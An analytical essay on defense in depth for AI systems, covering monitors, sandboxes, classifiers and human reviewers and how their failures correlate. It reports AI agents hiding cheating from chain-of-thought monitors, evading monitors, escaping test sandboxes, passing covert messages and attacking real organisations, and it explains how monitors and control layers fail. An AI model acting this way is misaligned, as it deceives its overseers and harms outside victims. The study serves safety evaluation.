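A fixed filter may miss more if training changes the text it screens, or protect less if people switch it off or ignore its alarms, even though it can't relax as a nurse can. Some of the evidence for these effects comes from comparing a layer's performance under different conditions. Some comes from incidents, which offer no such comparison, and the rest is plausible reasoning that nobody has tested.

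### Training a model to look harmless

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another model, can read this text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a task.

Suppose a developer also uses the monitor in training and lowers the model's reward whenever the monitor finds a bad plan. The model can then avoid the penalty by no longer misbehaving, or by misbehaving without mentioning it in the reasoning. The monitor can't distinguish the two, so both earn the same reward, and training may produce some of each. To the extent that training produces hidden misbehavior, the monitor misses more, even though the monitor itself hasn't changed.

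OpenAI researchers measured this effect in 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. A monitor that read a model's reasoning caught cheating on programming tasks much more reliably than one that saw only the model's actions and answers. When the researchers based part of the model's reward on the monitor's judgment, a little training reduced the cheating. With too much training, the model still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed the cheating. The researchers suggested that developers might have to avoid strong training pressure on the reasoning, even if their models performed somewhat worse.

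A developer can reduce the pressure by hiding the reasoning from the automated graders that set the reward. Some pressure may remain, because the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, and training it to write harmless-looking answers could also affect how it reasons. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers helped write another 2025 paper, which called monitoring reasoning valuable but "fragile".

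### Fewer flags for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor through its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI writes that Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. It could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. The model's safety documentation, as quoted by The Stack, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use its reasoning. The decline appeared in OpenAI's standard evaluations as well as in tests that encouraged evasion, according to a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

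OpenAI has measured the decline, but its overview doesn't give a cause. Training pressure is one plausible explanation. Another is Astra's use of "looped Transformers", a technique that passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly. Safety experts told Fortune (September 2026) that the technique alarmed them, mainly because other companies might take it further until nobody could read their models' reasoning. They didn't claim that it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. A more capable model may also need to write less down. To separate these explanations, OpenAI could train two otherwise identical models, hide only one model's reasoning from the graders, and compare how much a monitor catches.

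OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning it more reliably behaves as its developers intend. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. But the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how much of that misbehavior the monitor catches. Suppose Sol misbehaves 20 times and the monitor flags 18 cases. Astra would get 9 flags if it misbehaved 10 times and the monitor still caught 90%, but also if it misbehaved 20 times and the monitor caught only 45%.

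The improvement is probably real, because OpenAI found in other tests that Astra was better at staying within its authorized limits. But the halving of flags is weak evidence of its size, unless OpenAI checked the flags against a record of misbehavior that didn't depend on the monitor.

Training that really improves a model's behavior could still leave more misbehavior undetected. If training cut the number of dangerous actions from 100 to 50 while the monitor's miss rate rose from 20% to 50%, the monitor would miss 25 dangerous actions instead of 20.

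One protection is another layer that never reads the reasoning. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, may carry out an action. The classifier sees the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not what the agent writes about them, so the agent's explanations can't lead it to approve an action. It could still block a harmful command even if the agent's reasoning concealed the command's purpose. It would be less useful against a plan whose individual steps all looked harmless, which a monitor that reads the reasoning might catch.

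### Testing with the filters off

In the summer of 2026, AI agents acted against real people and companies during tests of their hacking ability at three organizations. The reports on these incidents are the best evidence so far of how isolation relates to the other layers.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company's agents got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent invented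 online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards missing | Hacking filters, the usual safety instructions, and another model's review of risky actions | Filters and monitoring against misuse | The developers' hacking filters |
| Internet access | Restricted, but agents got around the restrictions | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
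| Reason given for testing without filters | To measure the model's full ability | To measure the model's full ability | To measure the model's full ability |

The reason for turning the filters off makes sense, because a filter that blocks hacking would hide how well a model can hack. None of the three organizations says that it turned its filters off because it trusted isolation. Anthropic comes closest when it writes that testing without the usual safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", but this describes when such testing is safe rather than why Anthropic did it.

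AISI's test is also evidence against the idea that trust in isolation explains the missing filters. AISI turned the filters off even though it had deliberately left internet access open. It isolated the agents from its own systems but put no barrier between the agents and the people they targeted.

The missing layers therefore look more like shared-cause dependence than behavioral coupling. Several safeguards were removed for the same reason, to measure a model's full ability, and at OpenAI and Anthropic this left isolation as the main safeguard. Anyone who estimated the risk by multiplying the miss rates of all the safeguards in the public product would have counted layers that the tests didn't have.

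Measuring a model's ability requires that nothing block it, but testers can still watch it, so the wish to measure ability doesn't explain why monitoring was weak. Leaving the ordinary hacking filter on as an alarm would have helped little, because it would have gone off whenever the model did its assigned task. The testers needed a monitor that could recognize an agent leaving the test. AISI had only general security monitoring, and OpenAI had monitored reasoning mainly in coding agents used by its own staff. Neither organization says it went without a better monitor because it trusted another layer.

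The isolation of agents at OpenAI also had a shared weakness. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in separate sealed environments, called sandboxes, but could all reach the same internal server for software packages. They used it to exchange messages, and some reached the internet through it.

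### When one safeguard is a reason to do without another

AISI does record one case where confidence in one layer, the models' training, was part of the reason for leaving out a simple safeguard. Its testers hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing the internet, and AISI explains that it was previously "not clear that such instructions were necessary when using models with alignment training". This is behavioral coupling documented in an incident, though nobody has measured how much the missing instructions mattered.

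Telling the models what not to do may have mattered a lot. After its own incident, OpenAI reran the test with the instructions and surrounding software from its public products. The models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell, in some cases by a hundredfold or more. OpenAI changed the software as well as the instructions, and parts of this work are preliminary, so we can't credit the whole drop to the instructions.

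In Anthropic's incidents, being told about a safeguard that didn't exist seems to have weakened the models' restraint. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with the company running the tests, the internet was open. The models then attacked real systems as if those systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing a malicious software package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, and published the package.

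Fifteen real systems ran the malicious package before the registry's security software removed it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from the registry as safe to install, and the malicious code used the scanner to steal the company's credentials. The scanner is a good example of what Li and Thimbleby called a drip in hot cheese, because a layer meant to find the hazard let it in.

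Like the Tupolev's cockpit recording, Mythos 5's written reasoning is unusually direct evidence that a claim about one layer affected another. But a false belief about isolation can't explain every case. In all four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in its reasoning that its target was real and continued the attack. Mythos 5 also took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's test, where the internet was open by design, though AISI can't say to what extent the model thought the situation was fictional. Anthropic could measure how a belief in isolation affects models' behavior by putting them in a sealed copy of the internet and telling only half of them that it is simulated.

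At OpenAI, a hole in isolation may also have weakened the model's training. Agents began leaving each other messages on the package server in May, during training runs. OpenAI later found that it had sometimes rewarded models for probing parts of their environment that they weren't supposed to use, and that such probing had increased over one of the training runs behind the main model in the incident. The agents that set up a new message board on 8 July had trained while the old one existed. If training in a sandbox with a hole made the model more inclined to look for others, later sandboxes had to withstand more probing. The timing fits, but this is only plausible, because OpenAI has no copy of the model trained without the hole for comparison.

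### When an alarm gets a response

One layer can also help another by raising an alarm that makes people look more closely. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They then searched all 122 runs and found problems in 10. The alert made up for some of the missing monitoring, but the agents had been taking unsanctioned actions since 25 July.

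The same kind of coupling failed at first at OpenAI. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test that were passing messages and using the package server to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken control of the server, so they replaced it and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet the next day and inside Hugging Face's systems on 11 July.

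OpenAI doesn't explain the on-call staff's advice. They may have trusted the sandbox, or they may have thought that this was normal behavior in a hacking test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these events among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Outside investigators couldn't settle why the staff gave this advice. Two people from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI, according to METR's report on the incident (2026). But Fortune (August 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

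When another alert came on 19 July, responders began stopping the tests within six hours, but the break-in at Hugging Face was already over. OpenAI's disclosure two days later prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and the review found incidents going back to April. Anthropic, its testing partner and the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach had all missed them. An alarm at one company had therefore led to closer checks at another, an effect that a diagram of either company's layers would not have shown.

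All three organizations have since strengthened isolation and monitoring, but none says in these reports that it will leave hacking filters on when it measures a model's ability. AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default, and is adding monitors that can block an agent during a test. Anthropic promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on its testing partners. It also temporarily halted some AI training, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's AI incident database.

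The most interesting change for this question is OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts. Its monitors now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, whereas staff would now be expected to pause it if they were unsure. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in, though it made that estimate with hindsight. A rule like this also works only while alarms are rare enough for people to take each one seriously.

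OpenAI also plans to monitor the reasoning of its frontier models throughout training, and to use more reward models (automated graders) to discourage misbehavior. It doesn't say in the report whether those graders will see the reasoning. If they do, they could cause the problem that OpenAI's researchers found in 2025 and make the new monitors less useful.

### Approving almost everything

Claude Code traditionally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. But Anthropic also tested how many dangerous requests people catch.

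The study hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The drop from 17% to 5% probably reflects fatigue, but testers who got through 50 requests may also have been those who click quickly. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in these results, because it was about to make "auto mode", in which the classifier approves most actions, the default for many users.

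We can work out from Anthropic's counts what a person would add to the classifier. The classifier let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only 6 of those, or about 5%, so combining the two would have reduced the misses to 110. The testers would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's. This suggests that people and the classifier find some of the same commands difficult, like the model judges that Yang tested, though the evidence is weaker if Anthropic used only a few different commands.

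The experiment measured fatigue and shared difficulty, not coupling. The testers believed they were the only check, so none of them could have relaxed because of the classifier. The laboratory studies of automation complacency suggest that people might do even worse if they knew about it. Anthropic could test this by repeating the experiment and telling half the testers that a classifier will check every command after them.

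Programmers also seem to become more lenient as they gain experience with AI agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by agents. Between their earliest and latest reviews, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they put 22% less effort into comments on specific lines. Their approval rate for changes written by humans didn't rise over the same period. The agents' changes also came to take 3.5 times as long to get through review, which suggests that reviewers had a growing backlog.

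A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that the effect of experience remained after adjusting for the date and for the size of the change. This makes it less likely that the effect came from agents improving over time. But only 65% of reviewers showed the pattern, and reviewers who approve more changes aren't necessarily missing more faults. They might have learned which tasks to give an agent, or which of its mistakes were worth looking for. To show that review had weakened, researchers would need to count the faulty changes that reviewers approved.

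### Watching instead of approving

People may also change when they check agents rather than check them less. An Anthropic study of how people used Claude Code in early 2026 found that automatic approval rose with experience, from about 20% among new users to over 40% among those with at least 750 sessions, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, about 9% of the time instead of 5%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes them as stepping in when something seems unusual. Anthropic cautions, in text reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), that some users may just have been adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

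So it's reasonable to believe that some review moves from approval to monitoring, but these figures can't show whether the monitoring makes up for the lost approvals. That depends partly on what the agent does. Someone who notices a bad edit a minute later can undo it, but noticing just as quickly that the agent has deleted the company's only copy of a database doesn't help much.

Auto mode moves human review later still. Some companies now let agents work overnight and have engineers check the finished code in the morning. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. If reviewers miss the same share of faulty changes as before, the proportion of changes that are faulty would have to fall by a fifth to keep the number of missed faults constant. But *Habituation at the Gate* found that people doing this kind of review become more lenient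 with practice.

This could still be a good trade. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing important changes to live systems.

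Auto mode also keeps rules written to avoid one safeguard from bypassing another. Many users who tired of permission requests had written rules that automatically approved broad classes of commands. Those rules would also have let the riskiest commands skip the classifier, so Anthropic suspends the broadest ones while auto mode is on.

The classifier itself has two stages. A quick filter checks each action, and if it flags one, the model reviews that action again with more careful reasoning. Because the second stage reviews only flagged actions, it can release a dangerous action but can never catch one that the filter missed. On 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, the filter alone missed 6.6% and the two stages together missed 17%.

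The second stage removes most false alarms. The quick filter alone would block 8.5% of ordinary actions, while the two stages together block 0.4%. That may be worth the extra misses if it keeps users from turning the classifier off. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions already start with permission checks bypassed, and Anthropic says that permission fatigue was pushing engineers at one customer, Gusto, to bypass them too. Nobody has measured how many users would turn off a stricter classifier, so we can't tell whether using the quick filter alone would make them safer in practice.

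If the classifier blocks an agent three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. These requests should be rarer and more serious than the ones people used to approve by habit, so users might examine them more carefully. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which hints at such care, though they may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous. Users might also pay less attention after the classifier has handled everything for hours. Anthropic could test this by inserting a harmless command that looks dangerous among these requests and counting how many users reject it. Anthropic said in October 2026 that it would soon make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps, so many more people will face these requests.

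## What should a defense-in-depth claim for an AI system show?

AI developers often say that defense in depth protects their systems, but having several layers doesn't determine how many hazards get through. Three layers that each miss 10% of hazards would together miss 0.1% if they fail independently, or the full 10% if they all miss the same hazards. The chemical and nuclear industries have rules about independence between layers. Applying those rules would improve most current claims about AI, although they barely cover layers that react to one another.

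### What developers claim now

The most widely endorsed claim is modest. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes defense in depth as a way to limit the damage when one safeguard fails. According to its November 2025 update, combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring "strengthens overall protection".

This claim requires only that layers help, so they need not be independent. It could be true of two model judges that share half their misses, like two of those Yang tested. It would be false only if adding a layer made the others so much worse that the benefit disappeared. That may be unlikely, but ruling it out requires an assumption about coupling, which somebody should test.

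The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the strategy with a Swiss cheese diagram, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. Readers may infer from this diagram, as readers did from Reason's, that the holes line up only by chance.

The inference matters because developers choose between building one good layer and several mediocre ones. Dung and Mai's ten techniques each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, the ten together are far safer than a single technique that fails 1% of the time, but if they always fail together, the single technique is ten times safer.

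OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a test for the whole system. Before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area, the model's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This test is sensible because what matters is how much harm gets through, but applying it requires an estimate of how the safeguards perform together. The framework lists a model's ability to undermine safeguards only as a research category, meaning that OpenAI was still developing ways to evaluate it.

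OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) comes closer to discussing how layers relate. OpenAI says it relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gets wider access. At each stage it evaluates whether the "combined protections" are sufficient.

Part of a defense-in-depth claim is an argument that the layers are independent. For example, OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can stop a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of an order. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research project building its own off switch, which removes one shared cause of failure. But somebody has to give the order, so the Control Room makes monitoring more useful but isn't a separate layer against misbehavior that monitoring misses.

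OpenAI also measures one relation between layers. It evaluates how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions, during training and before deployment. Training can make reasoning less revealing, so repeating this evaluation could show whether one layer (training) is weakening another (monitoring). The evaluation wouldn't give a joint miss rate, which also depends on what the other layers catch.

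### The September proposal

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines for making training runs safer. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes their three parts as alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI says it would ideally document all three in safety cases. It calls these an "aspirational north star" because it doesn't yet know how to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

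Several of the guidelines deal with coupling, though OpenAI doesn't use the word. OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide bad plans from the monitor. Its report on the Hugging Face incident had left this open. It also recommends that developers track whether models recognize that they are being tested, and set limits beyond which a run can't continue. Finally, it recommends that developers attack their sandboxes with saved versions of the models they are training, which tests the isolation against the models it has to contain. The reasoning behind these guidelines is more useful than simply asserting that the layers are independent, but it still needs supporting measurements.

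Under the proposal, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would also have to approve a run, according to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. These approvals may not be three separate layers, because the chief scientist might read the documents less carefully after seeing that the head of safety has signed, like the second nurse who trusts a signature. thezvi would add approvals from the board and technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't make the decision alone. This would bring in people with different information, but each signer would also have more colleagues to rely on. OpenAI could reduce this problem by having the signers write down their objections before they see anyone else's.

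The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage at which developers reward a model for completing tasks. This limit is important because a safety case argues that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains. A good case for a training run wouldn't show that the same model is safe on a customer's computer, where some of the safety layers are different and one of them may be the user.

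According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, some other developers and outside researchers are exploring ways to estimate the remaining risk from individual controls and "their effectiveness in combination". Combined effectiveness is the right quantity to estimate, but exploring ways to estimate it doesn't show that anyone has done so.

### Four layers that work as one

Some systems that developers call layered aren't stacks in Reason's sense. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a monitoring system with four "layers". Simple classifiers first screen a model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent examines the evidence in more detail.

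An investigation here requires the earlier stages to succeed, whereas harm in a stack requires every layer to fail. Suppose each of the first three stages misses 10% of real misbehavior, independently of the others. All three must catch the misbehavior for it to be confirmed, which happens about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The system therefore misses about 27%, not the 0.1% you would get by multiplying the miss rates. Like the second stage of Claude Code's classifier, the later stages remove false alarms but add misses. The stages may all be worthwhile, but together they should count as one layer.

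To find some of the problems its first screen misses, OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes the screen to further review. If reviewers find 20 real problems in that sample, about 400 problems that they would recognize probably passed the screen. This estimate excludes problems that both the screen and the reviewers miss, so OpenAI would also need planted cases or careful human checks. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the first screen and go straight to the AI reviewer because the classifiers are so sensitive.

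### What chemical plants and reactors have to show

Chemical engineers use a stricter test for what counts as a layer. Their method, layer of protection analysis (LOPA), starts with one event that could lead to an accident and multiplies its frequency by the miss rates of the layers that could stop it. A safeguard counts as a layer only if it can prevent the accident by itself, works regardless of what started the accident or which other layers have failed, and can be audited.

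Suppose a tank's level controller fails once in ten years and lets the tank overfill. An alarm tells an operator to close a valve, but this response fails 10% of the time. A separate automatic shutoff fails 1% of the time. If these failures are independent, the tank should overflow once in 10,000 years. But if the alarm uses the same sensor as the controller, a sensor fault could cause the controller to fail and also keep the alarm from sounding. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) therefore gives the alarm no credit, even if the plant keeps it, and the estimate becomes once in 1,000 years.

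A 1961 accident shows why the rule considers what starts an accident. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes how a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one of them, and the breakup of the aircraft made two more ineffective, so only a simple switch prevented a detonation. An engineer who applied LOPA's test to the loss of an aircraft would have counted only one of the four mechanisms as a layer.

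The nuclear industry also asks for independence, though its general guidance is less quantitative. The NRC's definition of defense in depth, which Ee and colleagues quote, includes "multiple independent and redundant layers of defense", so that safety doesn't depend on any one layer. The International Atomic Energy Agency divides defense in depth into five levels, from preventing abnormal operation to emergency response outside the plant. It wants the levels to be as independent as practicable so that the failure of one doesn't weaken the others.

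Neither industry's rule fully covers behavioral coupling. The atomic agency's aim comes close, but it concerns a level of defense whose failure weakens others, whereas the first nurse relaxes because the second is doing well. The tank's operator may also watch the tank less closely once the plant has a reliable shutoff. He and the shutoff share no equipment, so they could pass LOPA's test for independence. An audit might reveal that he has become slower, but only if auditors observe him on an ordinary shift. If the analyst takes a standard miss rate for operators from a table, the estimate won't reflect any change in his behavior.

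These rules would still help with AI. Ee and colleagues recommend that developers adopt "multiple independent measures" for the most important kinds of safeguard, and LOPA shows how strictly developers should interpret "independent." Two judges built on the same model would be hard to credit separately, as would a sandbox and a monitor that both depend on one server.

### Asking what each safeguard believes

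Leveson's alternative to drawing a stack is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats people, machines and organizations as controllers. Each controller acts on something according to its internal model of that thing's state. The analyst names the losses to prevent, then draws which controllers act on what and what information they receive back. Next, the analyst identifies when it would be dangerous for a controller to, for example, take an action, fail to take it, take it too late or stop it too soon. Finally, the analyst looks for possible causes, including an inaccurate internal model of another controller.

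Suppose an AI agent manages a company's servers, and both a classifier and a human reviewer must approve its riskier commands. The agent proposes to delete a database. One danger is that the reviewer approves because she believes the classifier has checked which database the command will delete, when the classifier sees only the text of the command. An analyst might recommend showing her what the classifier checked, or having the agent identify the database before it asks for approval.

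STPA is good for finding coupling because the analyst examines each controller's model of the others. It can also represent conflicts such as the one at Überlingen, where two safeguards gave opposite orders. But it doesn't estimate how often the reviewer will make this mistake, and the analyst has to think of the mistake first. A developer could use STPA to decide which interactions to test, then use miss rates to find out which of them matter.

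### A checklist

A good defense-in-depth claim for an AI system would do seven things.

1. Name the hazard and its path. "Our agent is safe" is too vague to test, but "an instruction hidden in a web page makes the agent upload passwords" can be tested. The claim should also say whether any one layer can stop the harm or whether several have to work together, as in OpenAI's monitoring system.

2. List what the layers share. This includes models, training data, suppliers, servers, staff and information. It should also include reasons for switching layers off, since a wish to measure a model's full ability removed several safeguards at once in the incidents of summer 2026.

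3. Report conditional and joint miss rates. The developer should run every layer on the same cases and publish the counts, along with false alarms. As Yang points out, false alarms accumulate across a stack, because any layer can raise one. If three independent layers each flag 5% of harmless actions, together they flag about 14%. Attempts that a layer stopped belong in the counts too. thezvi complains that OpenAI's proposal doesn't seem to treat a prevented attempt as a misalignment incident, and without those attempts nobody can calculate a miss rate.

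4. Test each layer with the others present and absent. For a reviewer, this means comparing people who think they are the only check with people who know about the classifier. For a monitor, it means comparing models whose training did and didn't use the monitor's judgments. The developer has to test the earlier layers as well as the new one, because a later check can make an earlier one worse.

5. Repeat the tests after any layer changes. Developers may not notice a change. Yang asked for one version of a model judge and received another in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only trace was a field recording which model had answered. A company that didn't keep this record could publish a miss rate for a judge it was no longer using.

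6. Track reviewers' effort and disabled safeguards. Useful measures include how long people spend on a request, how many planted dangers they reject, and how many sessions run with permission checks turned off. A joint miss rate from a test with every layer on doesn't describe a product that many customers use with one layer off.

7. State which adaptations nobody tested. Attackers may learn the rules, users may give the agent riskier work, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. In safety-case sketches from 2024, Anthropic imagined a model whose developers couldn't rule out that it could underperform on purpose or undermine monitoring. For such a model, good results on ordinary cases would leave the most worrying adaptation untested.

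The third and fourth items matter most, because they measure shared causes and coupling directly. The others help people understand the results and judge how long they will stay valid.

### One claim, rewritten

Suppose a company makes the following claim about its agent. This claim and all the numbers in this example are invented.

> Three layers protect our agent from instructions hidden in web pages. Each layer stops 90% of attacks, so only 0.1% get through.

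The company then plants 2,000 attacks and runs all three layers on them. Each layer still misses 10% when tested separately, but the later layers miss a much larger share of the attacks that got past the earlier ones.

| Layer | Miss rate on all attacks | Attacks that reach it | Attacks it misses | Conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 10% | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
| Model judge | 10% | 200 | 100 | 50% |
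| Human reviewer | 10% | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The joint miss rate is 10% × 50% × 60%, or 3%, which is thirty times what the company claimed. It could now write:

> We planted 2,000 attacks that used instructions hidden in web pages to try to make our agent upload passwords. Our three layers together missed 60 of them, or 3% (95% confidence interval: 2.3% to 3.8%). The judge missed half of the attacks that got past the filter, and reviewers missed 60% of those that got past both. Reviewers who thought they were the only check missed 45% of the same attacks. The filter and the judge read the same text, and reviewers see only a summary of it. We wrote the attacks in advance and did not revise them to get past our layers. These results apply only to the versions we tested, with every layer switched on.

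This version is less impressive than the first, but the company can learn much more from it about what to fix. If the reviewers' misses had been independent of the other layers' misses, the reviewers would have missed about 10 of the 100 attacks that reached them. When they thought they were the only check, they missed 45, so these attacks were hard to recognize from the summary. Knowing about the other layers raised that number to 60. Reminding reviewers to be careful could therefore prevent at most 15 of these misses, while showing them the original web page might prevent more.

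The rewritten claim also shows that the reviewers are useful, since the filter and the judge would miss 5% without them. Unlike the original, it lets a customer decide whether going from 5% to 3% is worth the reviewers' time.

### Is this too much to ask?

Joint failures may be too rare to measure, as Butler and Finelli concluded about failures in the most critical software. If a stack misses none of n representative planted cases, we can say with 95% confidence only that its joint miss rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a claimed rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a joint miss, and supporting a rate of one in a million takes about three million, which is more than any company can have humans review.

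But many stacks are probably not that good, and a rate of 3% is easy to measure. The reviewers also don't have to see every case. The company in the example could run its filter and judge on 100,000 attacks, find that about 5,000 get past both, and show reviewers a random 200 of those, mixed with ordinary requests so that the reviewers don't become suspicious. That would be enough to estimate the joint miss rate to within about a third of a percentage point. If nothing gets through, the company should report the upper limit its test supports instead of multiplying the layers' miss rates to get a smaller number. Yang reports such limits for stacks that had no joint misses.

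The objection is harder to answer for hazards that nobody knows how to plant, such as a model that behaves perfectly until it has a real opportunity to do harm. The developer can still reason about which layers would fail together, but it should present the result as an argument, not a measured rate.

An average miss rate is also a poor guide to how a system will fare against an attacker who adapts. Even an attacker who learned nothing between attempts could succeed by persisting. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 95%. An attacker who learned from each failure would probably need fewer attempts.

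The developer should therefore have skilled attackers attack the whole stack and report how much time, information and computing power they had. OpenAI already has teams of its strongest models try to escape its sandboxes and contact agents they should be isolated from. This tests isolation well, but a developer also needs to test all the layers together, since Alotaibi and Ahmed found that attacking layers separately can make a stack look safer than it is. The claim should also include how many failed attempts it takes before somebody notices and stops the attacker, since this limits how many attacks they can try.

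The average is useful even when attackers adapt, because many dangerous actions are mistakes, such as an agent deleting the wrong database. A representative set of past cases may be a reasonable guide to these mistakes.

If a developer had to complete a long study before adding any safeguard, it might add fewer of them or leave a known hole open for months during testing. Such studies would add to the burden of the safeguards themselves. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used to run the models it monitors. OpenAI also said that meeting its new security standards had caused significant costs and delays.

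LOPA suggests a good compromise, which is to separate adding a layer from taking credit for it. A developer could add a cheap filter without first measuring its effect on the stack. But until it had measured that effect, it couldn't use the filter to justify removing another check, releasing a more dangerous model or claiming a lower risk. An untested filter could still do harm, because reviewers may become less careful as soon as they hear about it. The developer should therefore plant a few dangerous requests for reviewers to catch before and after adding the filter, which takes much less work than a full study.

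Publishing an honest joint miss rate could also put a developer at a disadvantage, because 3% looks bad beside a competitor's 0.1%, even if the competitor got its figure by multiplying the miss rates of its separate layers. This is a reason for all developers to report the same measure. In December 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed common standards that would require companies to show they had adequate safeguards before their models crossed set capability limits, arguing that this would keep more cautious companies from losing ground to competitors. A rule that companies report joint miss rates would fit that proposal, but OpenAI left open who would enforce the standards.
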